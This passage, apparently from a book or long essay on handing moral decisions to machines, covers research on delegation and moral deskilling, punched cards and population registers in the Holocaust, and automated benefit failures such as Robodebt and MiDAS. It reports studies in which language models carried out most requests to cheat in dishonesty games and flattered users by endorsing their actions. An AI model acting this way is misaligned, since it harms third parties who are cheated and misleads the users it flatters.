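| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

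Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much people have to admit to themselves. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid knowing that it is a lie, but people who turn a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out the details without having told it to lie.

The explanation is plausible, but the figure for the dial overstates the effect. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the rate observed. Some may have settled near the middle without much thought. Measuring how far the reports were inflated gave the same ranking, but random settings would inflate those too. The rule-writing result is stronger evidence because participants had to spell out every lie. A quarter of them still asked for some cheating, compared with 5% of those who reported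 for themselves.

In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. They weren't noticeably more likely to ask the model to cheat than to ask the human agent. But in the die game and in a second game about declaring taxed income, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by obeying, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%. Reminding the models about fairness reduced their cheating somewhat, but adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the person's instructions worked best.

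The games were played for very small sums. In the die game, an honest participant earned 35 cents and a complete cheat earned 60. Cheating in the tax game took money from the Red Cross, which received the tax, but nobody had to face a particular person they had harmed. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Delegation also doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them less selfish in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. People may well behave better when they commit in advance to a plan that everyone needs.

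Still, the dial is uncomfortably close to how an agency might use its waiver program. A director who would never write "refuse families with a sick child" could set a target for the share of debts recovered and leave the program to select which families to refuse. If he had to go through officials, some might object. As we saw earlier, keeping an overworked official protects a family only if she sometimes acts on her conscience. Most of the human agents here did refuse to cheat, though it cost them money. A real official who refuses an instruction risks more than a few cents, but she can refuse. A director who replaces her with an obedient program loses someone who might have stopped him.

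### Moral deskilling

An official can object to a bad instruction only if she can still recognise one. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Shannon Vallor worried that people could lose this ability, which she called moral deskilling. Sociologists had long described how machines took over skilled craft work and left people who no longer knew the craft, and Vallor argued that the same could happen to moral judgement. Like Aristotle, she thought people learn to judge well through practice, by facing particular situations, acting and seeing the results. If machines take over those situations, people may never acquire the skill or may slowly lose it. Her examples included soldiers who leave decisions to automated weapons and families who leave the care of their relatives to robots. She didn't think the loss was inevitable, and thought technology could also help people become more skilled.

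Misselhorn's reply that people would have plenty of other occasions to practise is fair for everyday honesty or kindness, but less reassuring for a specialised skill. Bringing up children doesn't teach anyone to tell from forty pages of payslips whether a stranger can afford to repay 3,000 euros, or how much the taxpayer should put up with.

There is little direct evidence that moral skills fade when people hand decisions over, so people often point to medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI system that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% before it was introduced to about 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so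 the drop may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients or the workload.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the finding may not apply to moral decisions. Spotting a growth is mainly a matter of perception, and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed. No such test can show whether an official was right to refuse a waiver. The comparison is still useful because the system only pointed out possible growths, and the doctors made every decision. If a moral skill can fade in the same way, an agency can't protect it just by letting the official make the final decision.

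An official who has lost the skill also can't provide the oversight that Kuflik thought people must never give up. She could still sign the refusals, and the agency could still name her as the person responsible, but she could no longer check the judgements behind them.

### The dignity of the person who delegates

Susienka goes further than Vallor and argues that people who outsource grave decisions lower their own dignity. She takes the idea of "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who meant the sense that one's own part in running a society counts for something. In her view, people who leave society's hard decisions to machines come to believe they have nothing to contribute, and they stop noticing when the rules are bad. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on a man standing in front of her may begin to ask whether the law should require it.

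If an official at the debt office meets ten families in a month who misread the same form, the official will probably tell someone to rewrite it. A program could process all ten cases correctly, but the form would stay the same unless someone thought to look for the pattern. Delegation has this drawback even when every decision is right, though an agency could reduce it by having someone read a sample of the files.

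The official's dignity is less clearly at risk. Judges retire and doctors go into research, and nobody thinks less of them for no longer making life-changing decisions. If the agency takes fifty routine files a day off the official and gives her an hour for each difficult one, it has probably made her work more worthy of her. Usually the director, not the official, decides to buy the program, and she loses practice in making decisions as a result. If he leaves her to approve refusals she has no time to understand, she can complain that he has made her job meaningless, but that is an ordinary complaint against an employer.

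Susienka's argument is more convincing when applied to a whole society. One person can give up judging without much loss, but if nearly everyone did, hardly anybody would still be able to tell when the machines had got something wrong.

### An adviser that leaves the decision alone

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2018 that machines could improve people's moral judgement. Their artificial moral adviser would leave decisions to the user. She would enter her values and principles, and it would work out what they imply in a given case, using far more information than she could gather and without her tiredness or favouritism. It could also point out choices that contradicted her principles. They modelled it on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no stake in the result, but the adviser would start from the user's own values.

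The official might tell such an adviser that she cares most about children keeping their home. The adviser could then point out that she refused a similar family last month, or that she has missed the line about the hospital. Language models are already fairly good at listing the considerations in a case, which is much of what such an adviser would need to do.

An adviser that starts from the user's values will apply them even if they are bad. The official's prejudice against renters would do more harm if it were applied consistently. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggested in 2020 that the machine should instead behave like Socrates, asking for reasons and raising objections without steering the user towards its own answer. This would give people more practice, but it takes longer, and the official with sixty files might well turn it off.

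People tend to like moral advice from language models, but they may follow it without noticing. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from *The New York Times*'s ethics columnist. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants' judgements shifted towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most thought they would have judged the same without it.

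Models also flatter their users. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they rated its answers more highly. People might therefore favor the moral advisers that harm them most. Developers can train models to flatter less, and some say they have, but a firm that sells advice has a lasting incentive to keep some of the flattery.

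These experiments measured people's reactions to a few pieces of advice. They don't show whether someone who uses an adviser for a year then judges better or worse on her own. The debt office could find out fairly easily by having its officials decide every tenth file without the adviser, and asking experienced colleagues to review the decisions without telling them which files those were.

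## Administration by rules and punched cards before the computer

An official with a printed table can decide a family's case as mechanically as a computer program. If the debt office had existed in 1930, its director could have told clerks to waive half the debt of any household that had at least three children and earned less than a set amount, and to collect the full debt from everyone else. A clerk would have looked up two numbers and read off the answer. A family that earned slightly too much would have had the same complaint about the clerk as about a computer.

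### Weber and the judge as an automaton

The sociologist Max Weber described this way of governing in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) summarises his model as one in which trained full-time officials work in a hierarchy, divide the labour clearly and follow written rules. Weber writes in the extract in Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy* that the rules also strictly limit the means of coercion each official may use.

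Weber's officials decide cases "without regard for persons". This impersonality protects people. If a prince governs through his favourites, a merchant's tax may depend on whom he knows or on the prince's mood. An official who has to follow a rule can't charge his enemies more, and the merchant can work out in advance what he will owe. Weber called this calculability and thought capitalist businesses especially needed it, since they can't plan without predicting what courts and tax offices will do. He wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanised", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and any other feeling that escapes calculation out of their work.

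Weber also described the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in files and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom, with reasons read mechanically from the legal code. He remarked that people angrily rejected this picture, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come fairly close to it. He didn't think officials could do without judgement, but he expected them to have reasons for every act, and those reasons had to be open to debate. Weizenbaum's objection to computers as judges would therefore apply in part to Weber's human judge, who has felt shame and may have been burgled but keeps those experiences out of the verdict.

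Weber saw that calculability doesn't help everyone equally. He argued that people without property gain little from formal equality before the law because they want courts and officials to make up for their disadvantages, which officials can do only by departing from strict rules. The "undue hardship" clause is an attempt to combine strict rules with discretion. The rules protect the family from a spiteful official, but the clause lets her make an exception when a rule would harm them, much as Aristotle's equity corrects a law that is too general.

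Administration by rules does not protect people from whoever writes the rules. In a 1919 lecture, Max Weber said that an official may object to an order he thinks is wrong, but that if his superiors insist, his honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. Weber also observed that a well-ordered civil service keeps working smoothly after an enemy occupies the country, because the enemy needs to replace only the people at the top.

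### From a household form to a pile of cards

Herman Hollerith, who had worked on the American census of 1880, built machines to speed up the next one in 1890. By the 1930s many European countries were using later versions. A census with punched cards worked roughly like this:

1. A census worker went from door to door and collected a paper form from each household, with each person's age, religion, occupation and so on.
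2. Clerks turned the answers into numbers. A photograph in United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* shows women at work in the German census office in 1933, with a board that tells them to use the number 3 for Jews.
3. A clerk punched the numbers into a stiff card for each person. Each question had its own column or columns, and the position of the hole in a column gave the answer.
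4. An operator set a sorting machine to read one column. As each card passed through, a metal brush made electrical contact through the hole, and the machine dropped the card into the pocket for that number. If the column was religion, all the cards with a 3 ended up in one pile.
5. The operator could sort this pile again by district, and then sort each district's pile by occupation.
6. A tabulating machine counted the cards in each pile.

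A sorter of the period handled roughly 400 cards a minute, so one pass through the cards for a city of 100,000 people took just over four hours. The sorter worked the same way whatever group a code stood for. Officials had decided to ask about religion, give it a column on the card and separate out one group's cards.

This procedure gives totals. Turning a pile of cards into a list of people requires names on the cards, or numbers that lead back to the paper forms. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) distinguishes three kinds of population data by what a persecutor could do with them. Macrodata are totals for a country or a large city, which are useful for policy and propaganda but not for finding anyone. Mesodata are totals for a very small area, such as a city block, which police can use to decide which streets to search. Microdata identify individual people as members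 of a group.

### The German censuses

Dehomag, which had licensed Hollerith's technology in 1910, supplied the machines for the German census of June 1933. The American company that became IBM acquired 90% of Dehomag in 1922, according to *Significance*. The census asked about religion, as German censuses had done for decades.

The census of 17 May 1939 had a special count of Jews and people of part-Jewish descent. It classified them by their grandparents under the Nuremberg Laws, so it included people who had never belonged to a Jewish congregation. Households gave the information on a separate form in a sealed envelope. Exner (2002) points out in *Die Volkszählung von 1939 in Deutschland und Österreich* that the form contained everything the authorities later needed to deport people, including their full names, dates of birth and addresses.

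Historians dispute whether the secret police, the Gestapo, used these forms to draw up deportation lists. Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth raised the suspicion in 1984, a year after a boycott movement had helped to stop a new census in West Germany. In 2001 Jutta Wietog published a detailed study of the sources, which Exner summarises. She found that the data could have reached the Gestapo through the local population registers and a supplementary card file. The registration offices received the data in the spring of 1941, early enough for the Gestapo to use it in the mass deportations that began that autumn, but she found no document proving that it did. Many addresses would have been out of date by then, and the Gestapo had other sources, above all the membership lists that it forced Jewish communities to provide.

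The census was probably of little use in Vienna, where more than 90% of Austria's Jews lived, because the authorities had driven many Jewish families out of their homes and crowded them into three districts. In September 1939, four months after the census, the city's Jewish community carried out its own count and registered 65,822 people. Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations for the SS, controlled the community by then, and historians think he ordered the count, though there is no written record of the order.

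Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, argues that the census results played no part in the Holocaust. Exner more cautiously concludes that the evidence neither proves nor rules out that the statistical offices were directly involved. This seems right, because deportation lists don't usually record where an address came from, and many of the Gestapo's files no longer exist. Either way, the addresses would have passed from a paper form to a paper register to a typed list. The government could have used the sorting machines to count the Jews living in Leipzig, but an officer who wanted to arrest one of them needed the paper records.

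### The Dutch register

The evidence is much stronger for the Netherlands, where officials had built an excellent population register before the war. H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistical office, wrote proudly in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local government and help social research. The Germans invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who now ran the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the police find and arrest people.

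Seltzer and Anderson report that 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. These countries also differed in other ways, so the figures alone don't show that the register caused the higher death rate. Stronger evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where a smaller share of Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died than of Dutch Jews, though both groups lived under the same occupation and in the same flat country with few places to hide. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. The refugees may also have been warier because they had already fled once, but avoiding registration was probably part of that wariness.

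The register consisted of paper cards kept in town halls. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam register but destroyed only some of its cards.

### Edwin Black and the historians

The journalist Edwin Black made two main claims in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001). The first was that IBM and its head, Thomas Watson, had pursued profits in Nazi Germany for years without caring what the regime did with the machines. The second was that punched cards had enabled the Nazis to identify and locate Jews quickly for deportation and murder.

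Historians who reviewed the book largely accepted the first claim. Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, found Black convincing on how relentlessly the company pursued sales, but doubted the evidence that its New York headquarters kept running the European business during the war. David Cesarani, writing in Times Higher Education, thought the book contained shocking evidence that IBM had kept supplying punched cards to its customers in Nazi Europe, but he also thought Black judged people in 1933 as if they should have known what would happen in 1942.

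Both historians criticise the second claim. Black argued that deportations went so smoothly in the Netherlands because the Germans could use punched cards there, while in France the official in charge of the machines never handed over the lists. Friedländer replies that the Germans and the French police deported a far larger share of the foreign Jews in France than of the French ones. If the lack of punched-card lists had saved people, it should have protected both groups. Cesarani adds that the two countries differed in the character of the occupation, the terrain and the timing of the deportations. He notes that machines "only processed faster the existing data that humans collected".

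In eastern Europe, the Germans hardly needed lists to find Jews. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that about 4.5 million of the 6 million murdered Jews lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, often in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to find. The Germans usually ordered people to report to a set place at a set time, and people did. In many countries neighbours pointed out where Jews lived. The headquarters of the concentration camps introduced Hollerith machines in 1942 and used them to keep track of living prisoners and their skills, for instance to find which camps had tailors. That was also a terrible use, because it helped the SS exploit prisoners as slave labour.

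Friedländer does think that lists from the Hollerith system were probably the basis for deportations from Germany and the territories it annexed. Wietog's later search of the archives makes that less certain. Edwin Black keeps a web page, *Retractions*, that lists critics who have withdrawn statements about his work. The retractions may show that some reviewers treated him unfairly, but they don't address Friedländer's point about France.

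Black presents the French official René Carmille as a hero, and Carmille did join the Resistance and die in Dachau. Seltzer and Anderson, however, list him among the statisticians who took advantage of the occupation to propose large new collections of data, which put vulnerable people at further risk. Both accounts may be true. Carmille seems to have wanted a modern register and to have refused to let the Germans use it for murder, which would mean that the people on his cards depended on one man's conscience.

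### Block counts in the United States

In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and interned them, though most were American citizens. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau had published the first of several special reports on Japanese Americans, based on the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it gave the army totals for small districts. It later supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the removal.

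The army didn't need names, because it posted notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry in an area to report. It could use block totals, which name no one, to decide where to post the notices and to estimate how many people would report. Seltzer and Anderson say there is now general agreement that the bureau's help broke the spirit of its promise of confidentiality, if not the letter.

In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had no conclusive evidence that the Census Bureau had also handed over names. They later found some in Commerce Department records, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. In August 1943, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington because of reported threats against the president. The army had already removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast by then, so this disclosure can't have caused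 the removal. Seltzer and Anderson concluded that the bureau had broken no law, Fordham University reports, because the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 allowed such disclosures. The bureau had helped to lobby for that act, and even before Congress passed it, the bureau's director had been willing to let defence officials check information on individuals.

### Bauman on distance

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that ordinary features of modern administration had made it easier for officials to take part in persecution. If he is right, an official can help to kill people without hating them. When officials divide the labour, each does a small task far from its result. One copies addresses, another books a train, and neither sees anyone die. Each asks only whether he has done his own task well, which Bauman called technical responsibility, and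 not what the task is for. The files describe the victims as numbers or freight, so nothing in the office prompts pity.

Bauman drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what appeared to be increasingly severe electric shocks. With the man in another room, 65% of volunteers continued to the highest level. The share fell to 40% when he was in the same room and to 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. When somebody else operated the switch and the volunteer only helped with another part of the procedure, 37 of 40 continued to the end. The pattern fits Bauman's argument closely, although each version involved only 40 people and some of them may have suspected that the shocks were fake.

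Much of the killing in the Holocaust, however, can't be explained by administrative distance from the victims. Germans and their collaborators shot at least 1.5 million Jews, mostly at close range. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of middle-aged reserve policemen who shot about 1,500 people near the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942. Their commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen of some 500 accepted immediately. The others walked into the forest beside the people they were about to shoot. Browning emphasises conformity and deference to authority, while Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, argued in 1996 that the men killed because they hated Jews. In both accounts, the men could see what they were doing to their victims.

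Not all desk officials were indifferent. In the 1950s, Eichmann told fellow Nazis in Argentina that he regretted not having killed more Jews, as the philosopher Bettina Stangneth later documented. This conflicts with Hannah Arendt's portrayal of him at his 1961 trial as a man who hardly thought about what he did.

Bauman's thesis fits the statisticians better. Seltzer and Anderson examined the motives of six, including Lentz, Carmille and Dedrick, and found that ideology, patriotism and fear seemed to matter less than opportunism and professional zeal, though they warn that their cases may not be typical. Even so, zeal is different from the numbness Bauman describes. Lentz actively worked to improve the registers rather than just processing what he was given.

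Bauman called modern civilisation a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust. His thesis explains how people who would never have shot anyone could still contribute, but not why others did the shooting. Mass murder also doesn't always need much distance between killers and victims. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers used machetes on people they knew. They too had help from an administration. Colonial officials had set up a register that classified everyone as Hutu or Tutsi, and local offices were still sending monthly reports and lists to the capital when the genocide began.

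### Evidence about machines, or about officials

None of these machines had the power to decide anything. At most they supplied information to officials, which is the lowest degree of delegation, and people decided whom to count, arrest and kill. This history therefore can't show what happens when a machine makes moral decisions. Agencies that later used computers to decide benefits and debts provide better evidence.

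Persecutors also treated people mechanically without machines. Seltzer and Anderson quote an officer's memoir about the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, where the authorities counted the Apaches in 1884 and made each man wear a numbered brass tag. After some men had poached deer, an officer walked along the line "without a word, only looking at their tags", and picked out the ones he wanted. Anyone who blames computers for reducing people to numbers therefore has to explain what computers add to a practice that already existed.

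The record also weakens the case for keeping human officials because they might refuse orders. Humans were involved at every step, and most did what they were told, as Weber would have expected, while some did more than they were told. A few obstructed the process, as Carmille apparently did, but that doesn't show that human officials generally protect people.

The strongest lesson for delegation is that automation may reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. Lentz needed registrars in towns all over the country, punch operators and police officers, and any of them could have lost a card or warned a family. With one central program, a director might need only a technician who can write a query. This lesson is an inference, and few people on record refused, so we shouldn't assume that more chances to refuse would have saved many lives. After the war the Dutch deliberately kept their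 register decentralised, presumably to make misuse harder, but registrars in separate town halls had already failed to prevent it once.

Data can also outlast their original purpose. Methorst wanted his system to improve administration, but the people who used it for murder arrived two years later. The ultimate safeguard, according to Seltzer and Anderson, is not to collect or keep data that link individuals to a vulnerable group. The Dutch removed religion from both the census and the register soon after the war. However, a government that doesn't know who belongs to a minority can't easily tell whether it is treating that minority fairly, and some minorities have campaigned for the census to count them in more detail.

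The debt office faces the same conflict. It has to know which families speak a second language to find out whether its program wrongly refuses more of them, but permanently recording first language in every file would give some later government a ready-made list. The office could instead ask a random sample of families and keep their answers apart from their files. A sample of a few thousand families would be enough to reveal a large difference in error rates, and Seltzer and Anderson note that sample data are of little help to anyone who wants a list of a whole group.

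## Automated benefit decisions and their failures

Officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once decided for themselves who was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to these officials when computers took over their work.

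### From the counter to the design office

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal with citizens directly and have a good deal of discretion. In the 1960s the student grants department's computers only stored information and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students entered their own data, the agency needed hardly any clerks and became a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff maintain software, manage the process and answer questions and complaints.

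The Netherlands also automated its speeding fines. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer sent out a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

Anyone who writes such a program must decide what the law's vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis therefore argue that discretion moved from the official at the counter to system designers, legal policy staff and computer experts. The designers of the student grants system, for example, had to choose how to calculate travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. By the time Zouridis and Bovens (2020) returned to the subject, agencies were also using data science to decide where to intervene.

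The change has a benefit that Weber would have recognised. A program with no record of whether a woman can sew can't pay her less for it. The drawback, which Bovens and Zouridis call digital rigidity, is that the program also can't consider a fact it has no field for. They suggested that parliaments review how agencies translate laws into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let citizens point out what the program leaves out. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands later had weak versions of these protections or none, and harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

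### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to decide whether people had received too much income support and how much they had to repay. The department had long compared the earnings people reported with what their employers told the tax office. Officers used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year by checking the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, explains how the department replaced most of this work.

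Under Robodebt, the government wrote to the person, telling her to go online and explain the mismatch. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided her pay evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. It then recalculated her benefit for each fortnight as if she had earned that amount. But the law based her benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

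Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting that she has no earnings.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to lose | none paid | A$0 |
| Benefit the system says she should have lost | none paid | A$500 |

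The A$500 comes from an illustrative taper, the rule that reduces a benefit as earnings rise. The first A$150 of her earnings doesn't affect her benefit. The next A$100 reduces it by 50 cents per dollar, or A$50, and the remaining A$750 reduces it by 60 cents per dollar, or A$450. If her benefit was at least A$500 a fortnight, the system calculates a false debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$7,150.

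Someone who secretly earned A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, and A$1,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year, would have the same annual income and really would owe A$6,500. Nobody can tell from the annual total which of the two people owes money. Averaging does much less harm to people with steady work. If someone on benefit all year alternates between earning A$400 and A$600 a fortnight, the taper takes A$140 and then A$260, an average of A$200, which is exactly what it takes from A$500. The method fails worst for people who move in and out of work, the people income support is meant to help. Peter Whiteford, writing in Austaxpolicy, gives students as another example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

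The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously investigated in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging. Some of them had probably been overpaid, so the 76% figure isn't an error rate. But the department had good reason to expect mistakes. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, and the inquiry concluded that about 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

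Many people could have stopped robodebt. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging people's income might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022) reports that in July 2017 a tax official told the department to meet him urgently about its use of the data or "cease and desist". Tribunal members repeatedly set aside debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. A whistleblower said that officers weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already sent in.

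The scheme ended only after two people took the government to the Federal Court. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence, and two months later the government stopped relying on averaged income alone. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

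In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to the commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission didn't refer either for prosecution because it didn't have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the government had taken A$11,500 from without warning, called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

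Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider such a law and a body to audit automated systems, and that agencies publish their rules and algorithms. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle. But in November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, warned that something like Robodebt could happen again. Its main example, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, was a tool that sets how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and assessors may not correct it. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people about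 automated decisions, explain them and allow a review.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had its program, MiDAS, decide whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud, which is an even more obviously moral decision. The state's unemployment agency was under pressure to catch more fraud. Michigan Public (2011) had reported on an audit that estimated missed overpayments and fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million during the recession. The agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013.

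In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of the program's rules. The program looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over several weeks, which could create false mismatches, as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, including one asking whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, the program found her guilty of fraud. Many of these questions went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work.

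The law then required a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Someone who had supposedly received $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from her wages or tax refund.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that 93% of the automated fraud findings the agency had re-examined were wrong. Robert Charette gave a fuller count in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, covering October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings by itself, and 85% were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong.

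These percentages are shares of the people accused, not of everyone the program checked. Suppose a program checks a million claims, catches all 5,000 fraudulent ones and wrongly accuses 35,000 honest people. It classifies 96.5% of the claims correctly, but 87.5% of its accusations are false. An agency could truthfully report the first figure while running a terrible system. When a finding carries a large penalty, the second figure matters most to the accused.

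Claimants had little chance of getting anyone to stop the process because, according to state auditors, most callers couldn't get through to the agency. The agency stopped making fraud findings without staff involvement in August 2015, after federal officials and lawyers objected. Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every case and said that running a fully automated system had broken federal law. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) appeared, the agency was working through about 28,000 cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed victims to sue for damages, and the state settled a class action for $20 million. According to Bridge Michigan, MiDAS wrongly flagged 40,000 people.

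The software later failed in the opposite direction. Auditors found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time over 20 months and might have missed another $840 million, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. They blamed faulty programming. MiDAS could therefore treat claimants too severely or too leniently, depending on how it was programmed. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency called the system antiquated and said it would replace it (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). The replacement contract was worth $78 million.

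### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a machine helped to decide which parents to investigate, but officials made the decisions to take away their benefits. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a program trained on earlier cases to give each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

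A different rule caused most of the harm. Officials interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. Suppose a family received 10,000 euros in a year and should have paid 1,000 euros itself, but could prove only 900. The family would have to repay all 10,000 euros rather than an amount in proportion to the missing 100. Officials also decided that many parents with large debts had acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan.

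About 70,000 people later asked the Dutch government to recognise them as victims, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000. Some had only forgotten a signature or made a small mistake on a form. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

Officials, judges and politicians all had chances to intervene. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, told her superiors in a memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but they didn't act on it. That year the National Ombudsman criticised officials for stopping payments to 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parliament had demanded tougher action after reports in 2013 that criminal gangs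 were claiming benefits for Bulgarians who didn't live in the Netherlands.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government, which had already promised each victim at least 30,000 euros, resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in its February 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, that the same thing could happen again. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024. Thousands of parents were still waiting for decisions on their additional losses in 2025.

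### What officials would have done without the machine

To find out how much of this harm automation caused, we have to imagine the same laws and policies without the machines. The answer is different in each country.

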